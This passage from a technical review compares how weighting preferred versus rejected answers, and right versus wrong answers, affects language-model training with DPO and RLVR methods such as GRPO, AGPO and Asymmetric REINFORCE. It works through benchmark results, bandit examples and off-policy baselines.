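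The experiments used a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, about 209,000 pairs and 11 benchmarks in mathematics, reasoning, coding and question answering. GAW-PO averaged 41.99 over three runs, against 41.02 for DPO and 41.34 for the best competing method. The comparison with DPO is not quite fair, because the learning rate was 10⁻⁵ for GAW-PO and 2 × 10⁻⁶ for DPO.

A second experiment used the higher learning rate for both methods and varied β from 0.2 down to 0.002. DPO did best at about 0.02 and collapsed at smaller values. GAW-PO kept improving, reaching 47.82 at 0.002, above DPO's best result in the sweep. Lowering β from 0.1 to 0.002 improved GAW-PO's score by 5.8 points, six times its lead over DPO in the first comparison. The weights helped mainly by making this much looser drift penalty usable.

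Two control runs at β = 0.002 separate the effect of choosing which tokens to down-weight from the effect of reducing the negative signal overall. Giving every rejected token a weight of 0.489 resulted in an average score of 45.73, and random weights resulted in 44.46. A uniform per-response ratio of about 2 was therefore enough to prevent most of the collapse. Choosing the tokens added 2.1 points, more than half of which came from the coding benchmark HumanEval+, where the score rose from 62.4 to 75.4. The choice of tokens made little difference on the mathematics benchmarks.

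Computing the weights took 63 GPU-hours, compared with 40 for a training run. Developers can reuse the weights across runs, but they would need to compare the compute required with that of a simple search over one uniform weight.

### Comparisons with ordinary tuning

Anyone proposing a new loss should compare it with DPO at a good learning rate and β. Developers already search for both. For example, *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes sweeps over the learning rate, β and batch size for DPO. GAW-PO's comparison partly meets this standard, since it tuned β for DPO but used only one learning rate.

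The most thorough test of other remedies is by Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*. They tried at least six values of β and four learning rates for each of eight losses. One was Cal-DPO, which adds a penalty that pulls r₊ towards 1/(2β) and r₋ towards −1/(2β), and so keeps the preferred answer from becoming less likely. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, tuned DPO won 19.0% of comparisons on ArenaHard, a set of difficult instructions, and Cal-DPO won 15.2%. On a summarisation task with a smaller model, DPO won 91.2% and Cal-DPO won 91.4%.

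Gorbatovski and colleagues also tested a supervised fine-tuning term in ORPO, a paired loss that needs no reference model. After a separate fine-tuning stage, ORPO won 24.1% of comparisons on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark without the term and 13.4% with it, while tuned DPO won 23.4%. Razin and colleagues found that the same kind of term helped preserve refusals, so it may protect against displacement but lower general quality somewhat. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports that such a term largely stopped preferred answers from losing probability, but did not test whether they would have lost it without the term.

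Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, compared plain DPO with 19 alternatives on school mathematics, using a 1.5-billion-parameter model and five runs each. DPOP, which adds a likelihood term for the preferred answer, scored 3.9 points above DPO's 49.8%, and Cal-DPO scored 2.4 points above it. Neither difference was significant after correction for the number of comparisons. This is only limited evidence against the two methods, because Li used published default settings instead of tuning each method, and with five runs even a four-point gain could miss the corrected significance threshold. A software fault also gave 12 of the 20 methods identical final losses in all five runs, which makes the variation between runs hard to interpret.

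### Why a pair is not two weighted examples

In classical theory, weighting an example is like copying it. Copying a DPO pair copies both answers, so resampling the data leaves the ratio of positive to negative signal at 1. A developer can change the ratio only by altering the loss, which also changes what the model learns from text the two answers share.

Suppose both answers begin with the same 50 tokens. Each of these tokens has the same preceding text in both answers, so its positive and negative gradients cancel at equal weights. If the developer halves the weight on the rejected answer, half of the positive signal for the opening remains, and the model learns to produce that opening as it would in supervised fine-tuning. Weakening the negative signal therefore partly amounts to adding a positive one. It also changes the effect of lowering r₊ and r₋ by the same amount, which leaves DPO's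 loss unchanged at equal weights but increases it when r₋ has half the weight. In the earlier example, r₊ fell to −2 and r₋ to −5, which raised DPO's margin by 3. With half the weight on r₋, the margin would rise by only 0.5, compared with 1.5 if r₊ stayed at zero and r₋ fell to −3.

The classical correction for distorted probabilities has no counterpart here either, because it needs a single best probability for each case. A pair determines only how the two answers compare, so the loss can be the same whether the preferred answer is likely or very unlikely. Losses that score each answer separately, as Cal-DPO's penalty does, remove this ambiguity and are closer to the classical setting. But Gorbatovski and colleagues found that such losses did worse than purely paired ones with the 8-billion-parameter model. They suggest that pushing each answer towards its own level takes up capacity that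 the model could use for harder comparisons.

A suitable weight for DPO therefore depends on how similarly the model represents the two answers, which a developer can't determine from class counts or the severity of errors.

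## Right and wrong answers in reasoning training

RLVR avoids two complications of preference data. It doesn't treat an answer as bad merely because another was better, and it trains on answers the model wrote itself. It is therefore close to the idealised on-policy case, where only the sum of the positive and negative weights matters. In experiments, however, the ratio of the two weights also matters, especially for how varied the model's answers remain.

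### Why the ratio should not matter

In the idealised case, making right answers more likely and making wrong ones less likely are the same change, so the expected update is

(w₊ + w₋) · ∇p

where p is the probability of a right answer. This identity requires constant weights, exactly two outcomes and an average over all the answers that the current model might write. Unlike in cost-sensitive classification, the weights have no decision threshold to move, because a right answer is better than a wrong one at any weights.

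Suppose a problem has one right answer with probability 0.2 and two wrong answers with probabilities 0.5 and 0.3. Each answer has its own logit. Rewarding a sampled answer raises its logit by 1 minus its probability and lowers each other answer's logit by that answer's probability. Penalising the sampled answer does the reverse.

| Training | Sampled answer | Chance | Right (0.2) | Wrong A (0.5) | Wrong B (0.3) |
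|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positives only | Right | 20% | +0.8 | −0.5 | −0.3 |
| Positives only | Average over all samples | – | +0.16 | −0.10 | −0.06 |
| Negatives only | Wrong A | 50% | +0.2 | −0.5 | +0.3 |
| Negatives only | Wrong B | 30% | +0.2 | +0.5 | −0.7 |
| Negatives only | Average over all samples | – | +0.16 | −0.10 | −0.06 |

Training on positives only and training on negatives only produce the same average update, but their individual updates differ. With positives only, four in five samples produce no update and one in five produces a large one. With negatives only, four in five samples make the right answer slightly more likely, but each also makes one of the wrong answers more likely.

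### What real training adds

A training run samples a few answers rather than computing the average, updates the model, and then samples from the changed model, so an unlucky draw can affect all later draws. Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) studied this in *Beyond variance reduction* using bandits, problems where a learner repeatedly chooses among a few options. With three options worth 1, 0.7 and 0, they compared two baselines that gave equally noisy updates. All 15 runs with the higher baseline ended at the best option, but some runs with the lower one settled permanently on the second-best.

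Chung and colleagues call the second pattern committal behaviour. A low baseline makes most updates positive, so the learner becomes more likely to repeat whatever it just did. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) notes earlier suggestions that baselines may help more by reducing this behaviour than by reducing noise.

RLVR does not reward wrong answers, so the bandit result does not apply directly. The closer parallel is a problem with several right solutions. Suppose solution A has probability 0.3, solution B has 0.1, and one wrong answer has the remaining 0.6. On average, training on only positives or only negatives raises A's logit by 0.18 and B's by 0.06. But with positives only, every sample of A lowers B's logit by 0.1. B is missing from 43% of groups of eight answers, so its probability can fall, making it rarer in the next group. With negatives only, every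 wrong sample raises the logits of both solutions.

The same asymmetry appears when the model always or never solves a problem. When it always does, the expected update is zero. Negatives-only training makes no update at all, but positives-only training keeps pushing towards whichever right solutions it samples. When the model never solves the problem, positives-only training makes no update, and negatives-only training pushes away from whichever wrong answers it samples, with no right answer to move towards. Positive signals should therefore narrow a model's answers on easy problems, and negative signals should spread them out on hard ones.

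Other departures from the ideal also let the ratio matter:

- **Reused data.** After the first update on a batch, the answers no longer come from the current model, and clipping limits positive and negative updates differently.
- **The optimizer.** Adam, the usual choice, divides each parameter's step by a running estimate of its gradient's size. Doubling both weights therefore changes little, while changing their ratio alters the noise and with it the step size.
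- **Weights that vary between problems.** The sum of the weights then determines how much each problem counts. GRPO's division by the standard deviation gives a problem with a 10% success rate 1.67 times the combined weight of one with a 50% rate. *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that deliberately uneven weighting of problems can help, particularly when training from scratch.

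### Training on one kind of answer

Zhu and colleagues separated the two signals by training models on only their right answers or only their wrong ones, using the 7,500 training problems of MATH. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH test set and on AIME 2025, a harder competition. It also includes GRPO for comparison.

| Training | MATH pass@1 | MATH pass@256 | AIME pass@1 | AIME pass@256 |
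|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Positives only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Negatives only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| Both, per-response ratio 0.1 | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |

Penalizing wrong answers, without rewarding right ones, raised MATH pass@1 by 12.5 points. This surprised Zhu and colleagues, but the identity predicts it. The identity does not predict the difference at 256 attempts, where positives-only training lost 5.7 points and negatives-only training lost none. With just four attempts, the positives-only model already did worse than the original model. Its entropy on the test set fell quickly, while the negatives-only model's entropy stayed close to the original's.

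The AIME results are less certain. The competition has 30 problems, so the gap between 46.7 and 53.3 is two problems.

Zhu and colleagues did not include plain rewards of +1 and −1 in this comparison, so it does not isolate the effect of reducing the positive weight. *AGPO* repeated much of the experiment and added this case. On MATH, equal weights gave a pass@1 of 74.1 and a pass@256 of 92.3, compared with 76.3 and 96.6 for a ratio of 0.1. Equal weights therefore performed much like positive rewards alone. One reason may be that, at an accuracy of 74%, right answers have almost three times the total weight of wrong ones.

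The rerun also indicates how much scores vary between set-ups. The results for GRPO and the 0.1 ratio agreed to within a point, but PPO's pass@256 was 96.3 in the original and 94.8 in the rerun, so differences of about a point between methods mean little.

The other model Zhu and colleagues trained, Qwen3-4B, can reason at length in a "thinking" mode or answer more directly. They trained and tested it in the direct mode. Negatives-only training raised MATH pass@1 to 94.0 and GRPO raised it to 93.9, close to the untrained thinking mode's 94.5. Positives-only training brought no improvement and lowered pass@k on two of the three benchmarks. The penalties seem to have brought out an ability the model already had here, so this setting favours a method that cannot show the model anything new.

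Negatives-only training also got worse after hundreds of gradient steps, but training at a ratio of 0.1 did not. Stability appears to require some positive signal, though a small amount is enough.

### The token-level explanation

Zhu and colleagues explain their results by what happens to single tokens. A penalty lowers the logit of the sampled token and raises all others in proportion to their current probabilities. They argue that this has three benefits:

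1. Tokens that the model predicts with near certainty, such as those required by grammar, hardly change.
2. The freed probability goes to alternatives that the model already finds plausible.
3. Updates stop once the model no longer makes the mistake.

A reward has the opposite effect on alternatives. It lowers every token except the sampled one, including tokens that begin other correct solutions.

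The first benefit applies to both signals, because the gradient for a reward contains the same factor and shrinks just as much near certainty. The other two reflect real differences between rewards and penalties, but only in single updates. Averaged over everything the model might write, rewards and penalties redistribute probability identically. The identity describes this average, so it is compatible with the token-level account, which describes noise that a finite run never averages out.

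The derivation also differs from the experiment in using the token's raw probability. The training objective that Zhu and colleagues list divides this probability by the token's probability under the model that wrote the answer. For the first update on each batch, this division gives the gradient of the log-probability, the form the identity requires.

An update's effect on entropy depends on both its sign and the token's probability. Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* by changing the weight on the most or least probable 20% of tokens. Stronger penalties raised entropy when applied to probable tokens and lowered it when applied to improbable ones. Stronger rewards had the opposite effects. If a penalty halves the probability of a token that started at 0.01, most of the lost probability goes to whichever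 token was already dominant. Penalties usually preserve variety because a model that writes its own answers mostly samples probable tokens.

### Other models and a sweep of weights

Tang and colleagues repeated the one-sided training on three models and compared it with DAPO, a refinement of GRPO that skips problems on which all sampled answers are right or all are wrong. They used a larger mathematics dataset and 300 training steps. The results differed sharply:

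- **Qwen2.5-Math-7B** improved with either signal alone, but less than with both. Negatives-only training merely matched DAPO at 32 attempts.
- **DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B**, which had learned to reason from a stronger model's answers, got worse with either signal alone and improved only with both.
- **Qwen3-8B-Base** failed in two different ways. With positives only, it stopped reasoning and guessed the final answer. With negatives only, its reward fluctuated without lasting progress, and it eventually wrote garbled text.

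The garbled text fits the prediction for problems that a model rarely solves, since penalties push the model away from its likely outputs without a right answer to replace them. The guessing is harder to explain. A checker that scores only the final answer rewards a lucky guess as much as a full solution, and positives-only training never penalises unlucky guesses. But if a model guessed half the time and was right in 20% of its guesses and 60% of its worked solutions, the average update would still lower the logit for guessing by 0.10. Sampling noise or reused answers must therefore have played a part, unless the trained model's guesses succeeded more often than its reasoning.

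Tang and colleagues counted short word sequences in the models' answers. Positives-only training produced the most sequences from earlier correct answers, while negatives-only training produced the most sequences that had never appeared before. They interpret the new sequences as the discovery of new reasoning paths, but garbled text also contains many new sequences, so the count is weak evidence for this.

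They then varied the balance on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, multiplying the advantages of either right or wrong answers by 0.2, 0.5, 2 or 5. A larger positive weight made training reward rise faster but reduced entropy and shortened the answers. A larger negative weight did the opposite. Validation results were best when the positive weight was half the negative weight.

This figure is not directly comparable with Zhu and colleagues' 0.1, which is a per-response ratio. Group-based advantages start with equal positive and negative totals, so a multiplier on one side sets the ratio between the totals. Zhu and colleagues' 0.1 converts to a total ratio of about 0.2 to 0.3, which is much closer to the 0.5 recommended here.

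Tang and colleagues also found that the ratio of the weights mattered more than their absolute values. Weights of 2 and 1 produced similar training curves to weights of 1 and 0.5. In the ideal case with plain gradient steps, the sum would matter and the ratio would not. Tang and colleagues used a version of Adam, which largely cancels a change in overall scale, so the optimizer explains why the absolute weights mattered less. The effect of the ratio must come from other departures from the ideal case. Their runs left plenty of room for these, because they split batches of 512 into mini-batches of 32 and so made about 16 updates per batch, compared with four for Zhu and colleagues.

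Heavier penalties can also destabilise training. Developers often generate answers with one program and train with another, and the two can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. Tang and colleagues found that larger negative weights widened this gap, so their method, A3PO, reduces its extra weights over time.

### Questions without a checkable answer

Unlike math problems, open-ended questions have no single correct answer. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) tested fixed weights on such questions in *EAPO*, a paper that mainly proposes an adaptive weight. They trained Qwen3-8B on two Chinese medical datasets, RJUA (urology) and CMD (five hospital departments). The reward combined correct formatting, similarity to a reference answer and an AI judge's rating of the reasoning. An answer counted as positive if its reward was at least the average for its group of four answers.

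They kept one weight at 1 and varied the other from 0.05 to 5. Since these weights multiply group-based advantages, each ratio in the table is again a total ratio. The scores average two measures of similarity to the reference answer, each calculated for a single answer and for the best of eight.

| Positive weight | Negative weight | Ratio | RJUA | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Negatives only | 0.662 | 0.521 |
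| 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.627 | 0.517 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.661 | 0.518 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.672 | 0.508 |
| 1 | 5 | 0.2 | 0.669 | 0.513 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.648 | 0.508 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 0.649 | 0.490 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 5 | 0.618 | 0.495 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.598 | 0.467 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 20 | 0.635 | 0.480 |
| 1 | 0 | Positives only | 0.635 | 0.457 |

Zeng and colleagues conclude that a ratio of 1:5 (0.2) is best, which holds for RJUA but not for CMD. On CMD, negatives-only training scored highest, and ratios of 0.05 and 0.1 also beat both settings with a ratio of 0.2. The evidence for weighting negatives more heavily in general is stronger, since most ratios below 1 did better than most ratios above 1 on both datasets.

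Small differences in score are weak evidence that one weighting method is better than another. Zeng and colleagues list GRPO with both weights at 1 separately from the equal-weight run in the sweep, and the two scored 0.655 and 0.648 on RJUA. That gap of 0.007 is almost as large as the 0.008 between the best fixed weights (0.672) and the adaptive method (0.664).

On RJUA, the two settings with a ratio of 5 scored 0.649 and 0.618, which does not fit the idea that only the ratio matters. Part of the difference may be noise, but these runs also included a penalty for drifting from the reference model, which Tang and colleagues had removed. If the penalty's coefficient stays the same while both weights become five times larger, the penalty becomes five times weaker relative to them, so the absolute weights matter even with Adam.

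The choice of measure matters more than any of this. On CMD, the AI judge scored positives-only training 0.783, GRPO 0.649 and negatives-only training 0.544, which reverses the ranking by similarity. Zeng and colleagues left the judge's ratings out of their comparison of ratios. That comparison therefore supports using heavier penalties to make answers resemble the reference, but not necessarily to improve medical reasoning.

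### Weights that depend on the success rate

*AGPO* combines a strong negative signal with a positive signal that shrinks as a problem gets easier. With rewards of +1 and −1, its advantage for an answer is

(reward − group mean) / √(σ² + δ²), minus a further 1 if the answer is wrong

Here σ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and the constant δ, set to 2, limits the size of the first term. If one answer in eight is right, it gets a weight of 0.83 and each wrong answer gets 1.12. If seven are right, each right answer gets 0.12 and the wrong one gets 1.83. The per-response ratio falls from 0.74 to 0.07, while the total ratio rises from 0.11 to 0.45.

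The sum of the two weights stays between 1.89 and 2 at any success rate, so in the ideal case AGPO would behave almost exactly like rewards of +1 and −1. In practice, it scored 77.2 on MATH with one attempt and 96.6 with 256, compared with 74.1 and 92.3 for the plain rewards. Because the two methods emphasise easy and hard problems in nearly the same way, this is good evidence that the effect of weights comes from noise and other departures from the ideal case.

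The comparison with GRPO is less clear, because GRPO had a penalty for drifting from the reference model and AGPO's main run did not. A separate test of AGPO with a small penalty makes the comparison fairer, although GRPO's penalty was still five times larger.

| Method | MATH pass@1 | Olympiad pass@1 | AIME 2024 pass@1 | MATH pass@256 | Olympiad pass@256 | AIME 2024 pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
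| GRPO | 76.2 | 37.5 | 28.4 | 94.7 | 72.0 | 73.3 |
| AGPO with a small drift penalty | 76.3 | 37.4 | 28.5 | 96.3 | 74.4 | 76.6 |
| AGPO without a drift penalty | 77.2 | 38.6 | 30.1 | 96.6 | 75.3 | 76.8 |

With the penalty on drift, AGPO loses its advantage at one attempt but keeps most of its advantage at 256 attempts. The weights seem to have preserved variety, and loosening the penalty accounts for the higher accuracy at one attempt. Without the penalty, performance again declined noticeably in very long runs.

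### When negative signals generalise better

Tang and colleagues call negative samples "key to preserving generalization". On the distilled DeepSeek model, negatives-only training got lower reward than positives-only training on the training problems but did better on new ones. Both methods damaged this model, so negatives-only training generalised better only in that it did less damage.

How well penalties work depends first on what the model would otherwise have answered. In the three-answer example, each penalty raises the right answer's logit by that answer's own probability, which is 0.2. On a problem that the model solves once in a thousand attempts, the increase would be only 0.001. The untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B found a right answer to 96.9% of MATH problems within 256 attempts, so probability taken from wrong answers could move to right ones. *AGPO* tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama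 model on AIME 2025, where its initial pass@1 was close to zero. Every training method stagnated there, including those with heavy penalties.

Prior ability can't be the whole explanation, because the distilled DeepSeek model was already a capable reasoner and still got worse when trained on negatives alone. The larger number of updates per batch may have contributed, since penalties are harder to control on answers from an older version of the model. The model's answers could also run to 16,000 tokens, and penalizing a long wrong answer also penalizes many correct steps. No experiment has separated these causes. In the medical study, even the ranking of negatives alone and positives alone depended on the model. On RJUA, negatives alone scored 0.662 and positives alone 0.635 with Qwen3-8B, but with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct the scores were 0.614 and 0.624.

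The content of the wrong answers matters too. Di, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, trained a model to write convincing solutions with wrong final answers and used them as the rejected answers in DPO. This improved all three models tested, even after reinforcement learning, whereas ordinary wrong answers did not consistently help. *GRAIL* (2026) weights tokens by their estimated influence, and it reached its highest peak accuracy when it applied these weights only to wrong answers. One likely reason is that the influential tokens in wrong answers were concentrated around the errors, while those in right answers were spread out.

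Combining the signals is more reliable than using either alone. Tang and colleagues tested Zhu and colleagues' 0.1 ratio on all three of their models. Training with this ratio gave an average score over five benchmarks 0.8 to 1.2 points above DAPO's on every model, including the two where negatives-only training had failed. However, they reported each method's best checkpoint on those same benchmarks, which could hide a later collapse. On programming problems, Decugis and colleagues found that a preference for failures eventually reduced the variety of correct answers.

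### What pass@k says about calibration

Zhu and colleagues say positives-only training makes a model overconfident, but they measured pass@k and entropy, not calibration. Pass@k depends only on how probable a right answer is on each problem, while calibration also depends on how the model divides the remaining probability among wrong answers.

Two models can have the same pass@k for every k even though one is badly overconfident and the other underconfident. Suppose each gives the right answer to every problem with probability 0.4, so both have a pass@1 of 40% and a pass@8 of 98.3%. Suppose also that a model's confidence is the share of its samples that give its most common answer. The first model puts the other 0.6 on a single wrong answer, so it is 60% confident and always wrong. The second model spreads the 0.6 over a hundred different wrong answers, so its most common answer is always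 right, but its confidence is only 40%.

A high pass@k can also come from guessing. *AGPO* included a commercial test in which a model sorted products into three levels of relevance to a search. The trained model had a pass@4 of 85.0%, but choosing levels at random would score 80.2%. Guessing is much less likely to succeed on mathematics problems with open-ended numerical answers.

Under positives-only training, the share of MATH problems on which all 256 attempts failed rose from 3.1% to 8.8%, so the model almost never gave the right answer to some problems it could once solve. It was confident in a particular wrong answer only if its attempts often agreed on that answer. Researchers could check this with the same samples by comparing how often the most common answer appears with how often it is right.

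## Learning from answers an older model wrote

Developers often train on answers that an older copy of the model wrote, sometimes hundreds of updates earlier. Here, the relative weight of right and wrong answers affects the expected update, not only the sampling noise. Most of the evidence favours giving right answers more weight, which is the opposite of the usual finding for answers from the current model.

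### What a lower baseline changes

Suppose an older model solved a problem half the time, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. With the mean reward of 0.5 as the baseline, right answers have a weight of 0.5 and wrong ones −0.5. Lowering the baseline to 0.4 changes these weights to 0.6 and −0.4, so the ratio of total positive weight to total negative weight, ignoring sign, rises from 1 to 1.5.

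Lowering the baseline by 0.1 adds 0.1 to the weight of every answer. If the current model had just written the answers, this would have no expected effect, because the added gradients average to zero. When an older model wrote them, the added gradients on average make the current model more like the older one. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) therefore describes a lower baseline as ordinary training plus imitation of the old answers, both right and wrong.

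They also give an example in which the mean baseline fails. Three answers have rewards of 0, 0.8 and 1, and the older model chose them 30%, 60% and 10% of the time, so the mean reward is 0.58. Multiplying each answer's advantage by its frequency gives −0.174, 0.132 and 0.042, so the second answer's logit rises about three times as fast as the best answer's. Since the data never change, the model ends up always giving the second answer. With fresh data, the mean reward would rise as the second answer became more common. That answer's advantage would then shrink towards zero, while the best answer's would stay positive.

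### Penalties on abandoned mistakes

Suppose the older model often gave a wrong answer, A. The current model gives A only 1% of the time, but gives another wrong answer, B, 60% of the time and the right answer 39%. If each answer has its own logit, penalising A lowers A's logit by 0.99 and raises B's by 0.60 and the right answer's by 0.39. After one step of that size, B has a probability of 65% and the right answer 34%, so penalising a mistake the model now rarely makes has reduced its accuracy.

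Fresh samples would contain B 60 times as often as A, so training would penalise B too, but old samples may not contain B. In a real network, answers share parameters, so the probability taken from a penalised answer may not go to the most likely alternative. For example, training with DPO to prefer "No" over "Never" made "Yes" more likely.

### Asymmetric REINFORCE

The main study of lower baselines is by Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*. Their method weights each old answer by its reward minus a baseline V, without clipping, probability ratios or a penalty for drift. They prove that if V is below the old model's average reward, training converges to a policy that does at least as well as the old model. The limit gives answer y the probability

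max(0, μ(y)(r(y) − V) − τ) / (V_old − V)

where μ(y) is the old model's probability of the answer, r(y) its reward and V_old the old model's average reward. The constant τ makes the probabilities add up to one.

The difference V_old − V equals the total positive weight minus the total negative weight, so the condition V < V_old means that the ratio of total positive to total negative weight is above 1. As V rises towards V_old, fewer answers remain. When V reaches V_old, usually only one remains, and improvement is no longer guaranteed.

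In the three-answer example, a baseline of 0 gives the second answer a probability of 83% and the best answer 17%. If each new model writes the answers for the next round, the odds of the best answer against the second grow by a factor of 1.25 per round, and the best answer eventually dominates. A baseline of 0.48, which is 0.1 below the average, eliminates the best answer in the first round. Only baselines below 0.4 preserve it. The theorem therefore guarantees improvement but not the best result. Arnal and colleagues prove that a low enough baseline does lead to the best answer, though a very low one makes learning slow.

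These proofs assume a single prompt, a separate logit for each answer and exact averages. Arnal and colleagues first tested them on a bandit with 100 options worth between 0 and 1, where the old policy earned 0.54 on average. One round of training reached an average reward of at most about 0.89, although the best option was worth 0.999. Over 40 rounds, policies trained with baselines below the old policy's average kept improving, while those trained with higher baselines stayed stuck on a single mediocre option. Policies trained with baselines just below the average ended with lower rewards than those trained with baselines of 0.5 or less.

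Arnal and colleagues then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on MATH with rewards of +1 and −1. Every 250 steps, they replaced the model that wrote the answers. The baseline was the mean of eight rewards plus an offset between −0.5 and +0.3. Training accuracy improved as the offset rose toward zero, and test accuracy showed the same trend less clearly. Both collapsed at offsets of zero and above, and they collapsed sooner at higher offsets. In a separate test, all seven runs with an offset of zero collapsed, while training stayed stable with an offset of −0.1. The researchers tentatively recommend −0.1 and call for larger experiments.

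This is a small adjustment. At 50% accuracy, correct answers get a weight of 1.1 and wrong answers get −0.9, so the total positive weight is 1.22 times the total negative weight. But if all eight answers are wrong, the baseline is −1.1 and each answer gets a weight of +0.1, so the method slightly rewards wrong answers. Arnal and colleagues justify the offset by arguing that a model has less to learn from another model's failures. Rewarding those failures fits better with Yao and colleagues' account, in which the model imitates the old one.

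Later papers disagree about whether to subtract a positive number from the mean or add it. Yao and colleagues subtract it, as the original does. Decugis and colleagues add it, give the recommended value as 0.01, and list the method among those biased towards negatives. With rewards of 1 and 0 and an accuracy of 50%, their formula gives weights of 0.49 and −0.51 and a total ratio of 0.96. The original runs collapsed on that side of the threshold, so a developer who copied this formula would get the opposite of the intended effect.

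### The offset as pessimism

A learner with a fixed dataset can easily overrate answers that the data barely cover. The standard remedy is pessimism, which means judging each policy by the least favourable rewards still consistent with the data and picking the policy that does best under them. Cao and colleagues prove that lowering the baseline has this effect if the objective also penalises drift from a reference model. Their guarantee for the plain mean baseline requires data that cover every policy the learner might consider. With the lower baseline, the trained model does nearly as well as any policy that the data cover well, even if they cover others poorly.

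The proof explains the direction of the offset better than its size. The theorem's offset shrinks with the square root of the number of prompts, so four times as many prompts would halve it. Arnal and colleagues instead recommend a constant offset. Their experiments also had no drift penalty. Cao and colleagues show that without this penalty, the best policy is a stationary point of training only if each answer's weight includes the ratio of its probability under that policy to its probability under the old policy.

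### Penalties that fade with distance

An offset changes the weights of all answers to a problem by the same amount, including mistakes the model still makes. Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Curse of Repulsion*, instead reduce the penalty on answers that have become improbable under the current model. Without this reduction, each penalty makes an old answer less likely but doesn't weaken the next penalty. The push on the answer's own logit is proportional to one minus its probability, which is 0.99 at a probability of 1% and 0.9999 at 0.01%. The push from a reward, by contrast, fades as the answer becomes likely.

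For repeated training on fixed data, Huo and colleagues derive the same threshold as Arnal and colleagues. When the total ratio is above 1, the model can settle at a stable point beyond the one it would reach with positive examples alone. At exactly 1, the model generally drifts indefinitely, and below 1, no stable point exists.

DRPO applies the full penalty until an answer's probability falls below a threshold, then multiplies the penalty by (probability/threshold)^k. With a threshold of 1% and k = 0.5, an answer at 0.01% gets a tenth of the full penalty. For long answers, it uses the average log-probability per token.

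In a simulated task designed by Huo and colleagues, removing the penalties on remote actions prevented collapse, while removing those on nearby actions mostly did not. Moderate penalties also led to a higher reward than positive examples alone. However, the researchers had placed the best action beyond the positive examples, in the direction that penalties on nearby actions pushed, so the result shows that penalties can help but not how often they would.

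They also trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to reach a target. The training answers came from a fixed collection.

| Treatment of wrong answers | Pass@8 (%) |
|---|---|
| Ignored | 14.0 |
| One reduced weight for all | 14.2 |
| Asymmetric REINFORCE | 14.4 |
| Penalty fades with remoteness (DRPO) | 15.7 |

Giving wrong answers a single reduced weight was hardly better than ignoring them. DRPO's lead is larger, but it comes from only two runs at the best setting found in a search. DRPO solved 7.6% of the puzzles with one deterministic attempt at each, and Asymmetric REINFORCE solved 6.8%.

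### Balance in asynchronous training

*ASymPO* attributes unstable asynchronous training to a mismatch in log-probabilities between good and bad answers. Training with group-mean advantages and no clipping collapsed on all three models in the paper, which attributes the collapse to stale wrong answers with very low probability dominating the loss. To correct this, the method divides each answer's loss by its average negative log-probability per token. If this average is 0.5 for right answers and 2 for wrong ones, the weight of the right answers doubles and the weight of the wrong ones halves.

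*ASymPO* may work by favouring right answers, although the paper presents it as a way to restore balance. Training follows the gradient, not the value of the loss, and the gradient's weights were already balanced before the correction. Their total ratio was 1, the ratio at which Arnal and colleagues' runs collapsed. In the example, the correction raises it to 4. The paper also tested a fixed alternative that multiplies every negative advantage by 0.2, which raises the ratio to 5. This was stable too, and may have worked for the same reason.

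The table compares them with GRPO, which used the older model's probabilities. The scores are averages over six mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Measure | GRPO | Negatives × 0.2 | ASymPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Mean accuracy | 37.5 | 36.4 | 37.0 |
| | Pass@8 | 54.6 | 53.9 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Mean accuracy | 30.8 | 29.6 | 31.7 |
| | Pass@8 | 46.1 | 45.3 | 49.2 |
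| Qwen3-4B-Base | Mean accuracy | 45.5 | 45.5 | 45.1 |
| | Pass@8 | 60.9 | 58.1 | 58.9 |

No method was consistently best. *ASymPO*'s lead in mean accuracy on the Llama model comes entirely from AIME 2024, which has 30 problems. Without that benchmark, it and GRPO both average 35.0.

GRPO remained stable even though its advantages are balanced, probably because clipping acts much like a sharp cut-off on penalties for answers the current model is already unlikely to write. Yao and colleagues tested this on school mathematics, using answers from an older model. Removing only GRPO's probability ratios made almost no difference, but training collapsed when they also removed the clipping.

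### Why old and fresh answers favour opposite signals

Extra negative weight preserves variety on fresh data, while extra positive weight preserves it on old data, probably because a different signal fades in each case. On fresh data, penalties stop once the model no longer makes the mistake, but rewards can keep narrowing its answers. On a fixed set of old answers, rewards fade once the model has matched the rewarded examples, but penalties continue. In Arnal and colleagues' language-model runs, entropy fell faster at higher baselines, as expected under this explanation.

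Whether heavier penalties work depends on more than the age of the answers. Tang and colleagues made about 16 updates per batch and still got their best results with heavier penalties, but they also used clipping. A developer who limits how much penalties on old answers can change the model may be able to favour the negative signal on somewhat stale data.

### What importance weighting predicts

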